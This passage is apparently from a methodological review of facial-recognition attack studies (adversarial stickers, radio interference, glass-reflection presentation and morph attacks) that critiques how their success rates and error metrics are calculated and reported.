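Komkov and Petiushko then photographed four of the ten people in 11 more conditions, with and without the sticker, which gave 44 comparisons. Eight conditions combined head tilts and turns, and three used different lighting. The researchers reused the original stickers, as a real wearer would have to. Similarity stayed below 0.2 when the head leaned forward. It rose as the head tilted back, because less of the sticker was visible. They believe the attack survives such changes but warn that the sample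 is very small.

### When any rise counts as success

*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* counts any increase in a person's false non-match rate (FNMR) as a successful attack. Chance alone could produce such an increase for up to half of the people. The team showed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen and filmed each with a phone for eight seconds, once normally and once with radio interference near the phone's camera.

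The paper also gives the overall FNMR at fixed thresholds, so the two measures can be compared. These are the results at an FMR of 1%:

| Network | FNMR, clean | FNMR, interference | People counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNet | 7.6% | 7.1% | 54% |
| VGG-Face | 7.2% | 7.3% | 52% |
| SFace | 7.2% | 7.9% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 0.06% | 98.3% | 86% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

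On GhostFaceNet, the attack counts as successful for 54% of people, although the network makes slightly fewer errors than before. The rates of 52% to 54% for the first three networks are about what chance would produce. The success rate counts a person whose FNMR rises from 0.1% to 0.2% the same as one the system never recognises again. The fixed-threshold rates are more informative, since they point to a very large effect on DINOv3 and almost none on the others.

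Even the DINOv3 row is inconsistent. If 14% of people had no rise in FNMR, and the clean FNMR averaged 0.06%, the average under interference could not exceed about 86%. The paper gives 98.3%, so at least one of the 14% and 98.3% figures doesn't follow the stated definitions.

VeriLook, a commercial product that the team tested only at an FMR of 0.1%, gave the clearest result. Its FNMR rose from 0% to 22%, and the attack counted as a success for 22% of people. The two figures match because VeriLook failed on every frame for 11 people and on none for the other 39. The 95% interval for 11 out of 50 is 13% to 35%.

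Two design choices limit all of these numbers. The thresholds come from 1,225 impostor pairs, so the threshold for an FMR of 0.1% depends on the single most similar pair. The team also describes the genuine pairs as frames from the same clip. If so, the test compares distorted frames only with each other, not with a clean enrolled photograph. Frames whose embeddings all shifted in the same direction would still match each other, although the owner's phone might no longer recognise them.

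A better per-person rule would be to fix the threshold on clean data, compare each attempt with an enrolled photograph, and count the attack as successful if the person fails to match in at least a stated share of attempts, such as half. The evaluator could then report how many people fail this often with and without interference.

### Accepted impostors and undetected morphs

Biometrics engineers call it a presentation attack when someone holds a printed photograph, a mask or a screen up to the camera. The international standard for testing defences against such attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, provides three measures that matter here:

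- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attempts to pass as somebody else that the system accepts.
- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that a fake-face detector takes for a real person.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people that the detector takes for an attack.

The IAPAR resembles an impersonation success rate, but it is calculated over presentations. A presentation is one attempt at the camera and may last for many frames. *Ghost Attack* reports the rate per frame and per video. The team filmed 100 faces on a screen while a sheet of glass reflected a second person's face over each one, and sampled about 85 frames per video. A video counts as accepted if at least one of its frames is accepted. The table shows the results at an FMR of 5%.

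| Network | Frames accepted | Videos accepted | Frames matching the reflected person | Frames matching a third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.55% | 9 of 100 | 0.47% | 0.08% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 27 of 100 | 8.35% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 27 of 100 | 9.30% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 93 of 100 | 6.07% | 20.35% |
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 99 of 100 | 6.73% | 25.34% |

ArcFace accepted about a third of frames but 99 of the 100 videos, so its success rate is about three times higher when counted by video than by frame. The gap also depends on how the accepted frames are distributed across videos. If the 85 frames per video were independent, AdaFace's 8.35% frame acceptance rate would have produced a match in practically every video. AdaFace matched only 27, so its accepted frames must cluster in a minority of faces.

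ArcFace had the highest IAPAR, but most of its accepted frames matched a third person who had no part in the attack. At an FMR of 5%, about five of the 98 uninvolved people would normally exceed the threshold for any given face, so a blurred mixture of two faces can easily match one of them. The reflected person was matched in 6.73% of frames, hardly above the 5% expected without an attack. At an FMR of 1%, ArcFace still had the highest IAPAR, at 13.67% of frames, but none of those frames matched the reflected person. For buffalo_l, 7.26% of frames matched the reflected person, which is much better evidence of impersonation. The comparison with the nominal FMR is approximate because the team set the thresholds on other photograph collections.

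The APCER also needs a baseline. At the stronger attack settings, three fake-face detectors accepted 79.80% to 96.27% of the attack frames as real. They also accepted 89.75% to 95.00% of the frames without a reflection, even though those frames showed a face on a laptop screen, which the detectors should reject. The high APCER is therefore probably due more to weak detectors than to a strong attack.

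The morph attack classification error rate (MACER) is the share of morphed images that a morph detector fails to flag. It depends on the detector's threshold. In *Ghost Attack*, a ResNet-50 detector missed every attack frame at the default threshold of 0.5. When the threshold was reset so that the detector wrongly flagged 3% of genuine images, it missed 15.96% of attack frames. Across the four detectors, the MACER at that 3% rate ranged from 16% to 61%.

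A low detection rate matters only if the image also matches both people. The share of reflected faces that did, called the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), was at most 0.39% on any network, so the paper says the attack is not a true morph. Ordinary digital morphs made from the same photograph collection had an MMPMR of 29.5% on VGG-Face and 5.0% on ArcFace.
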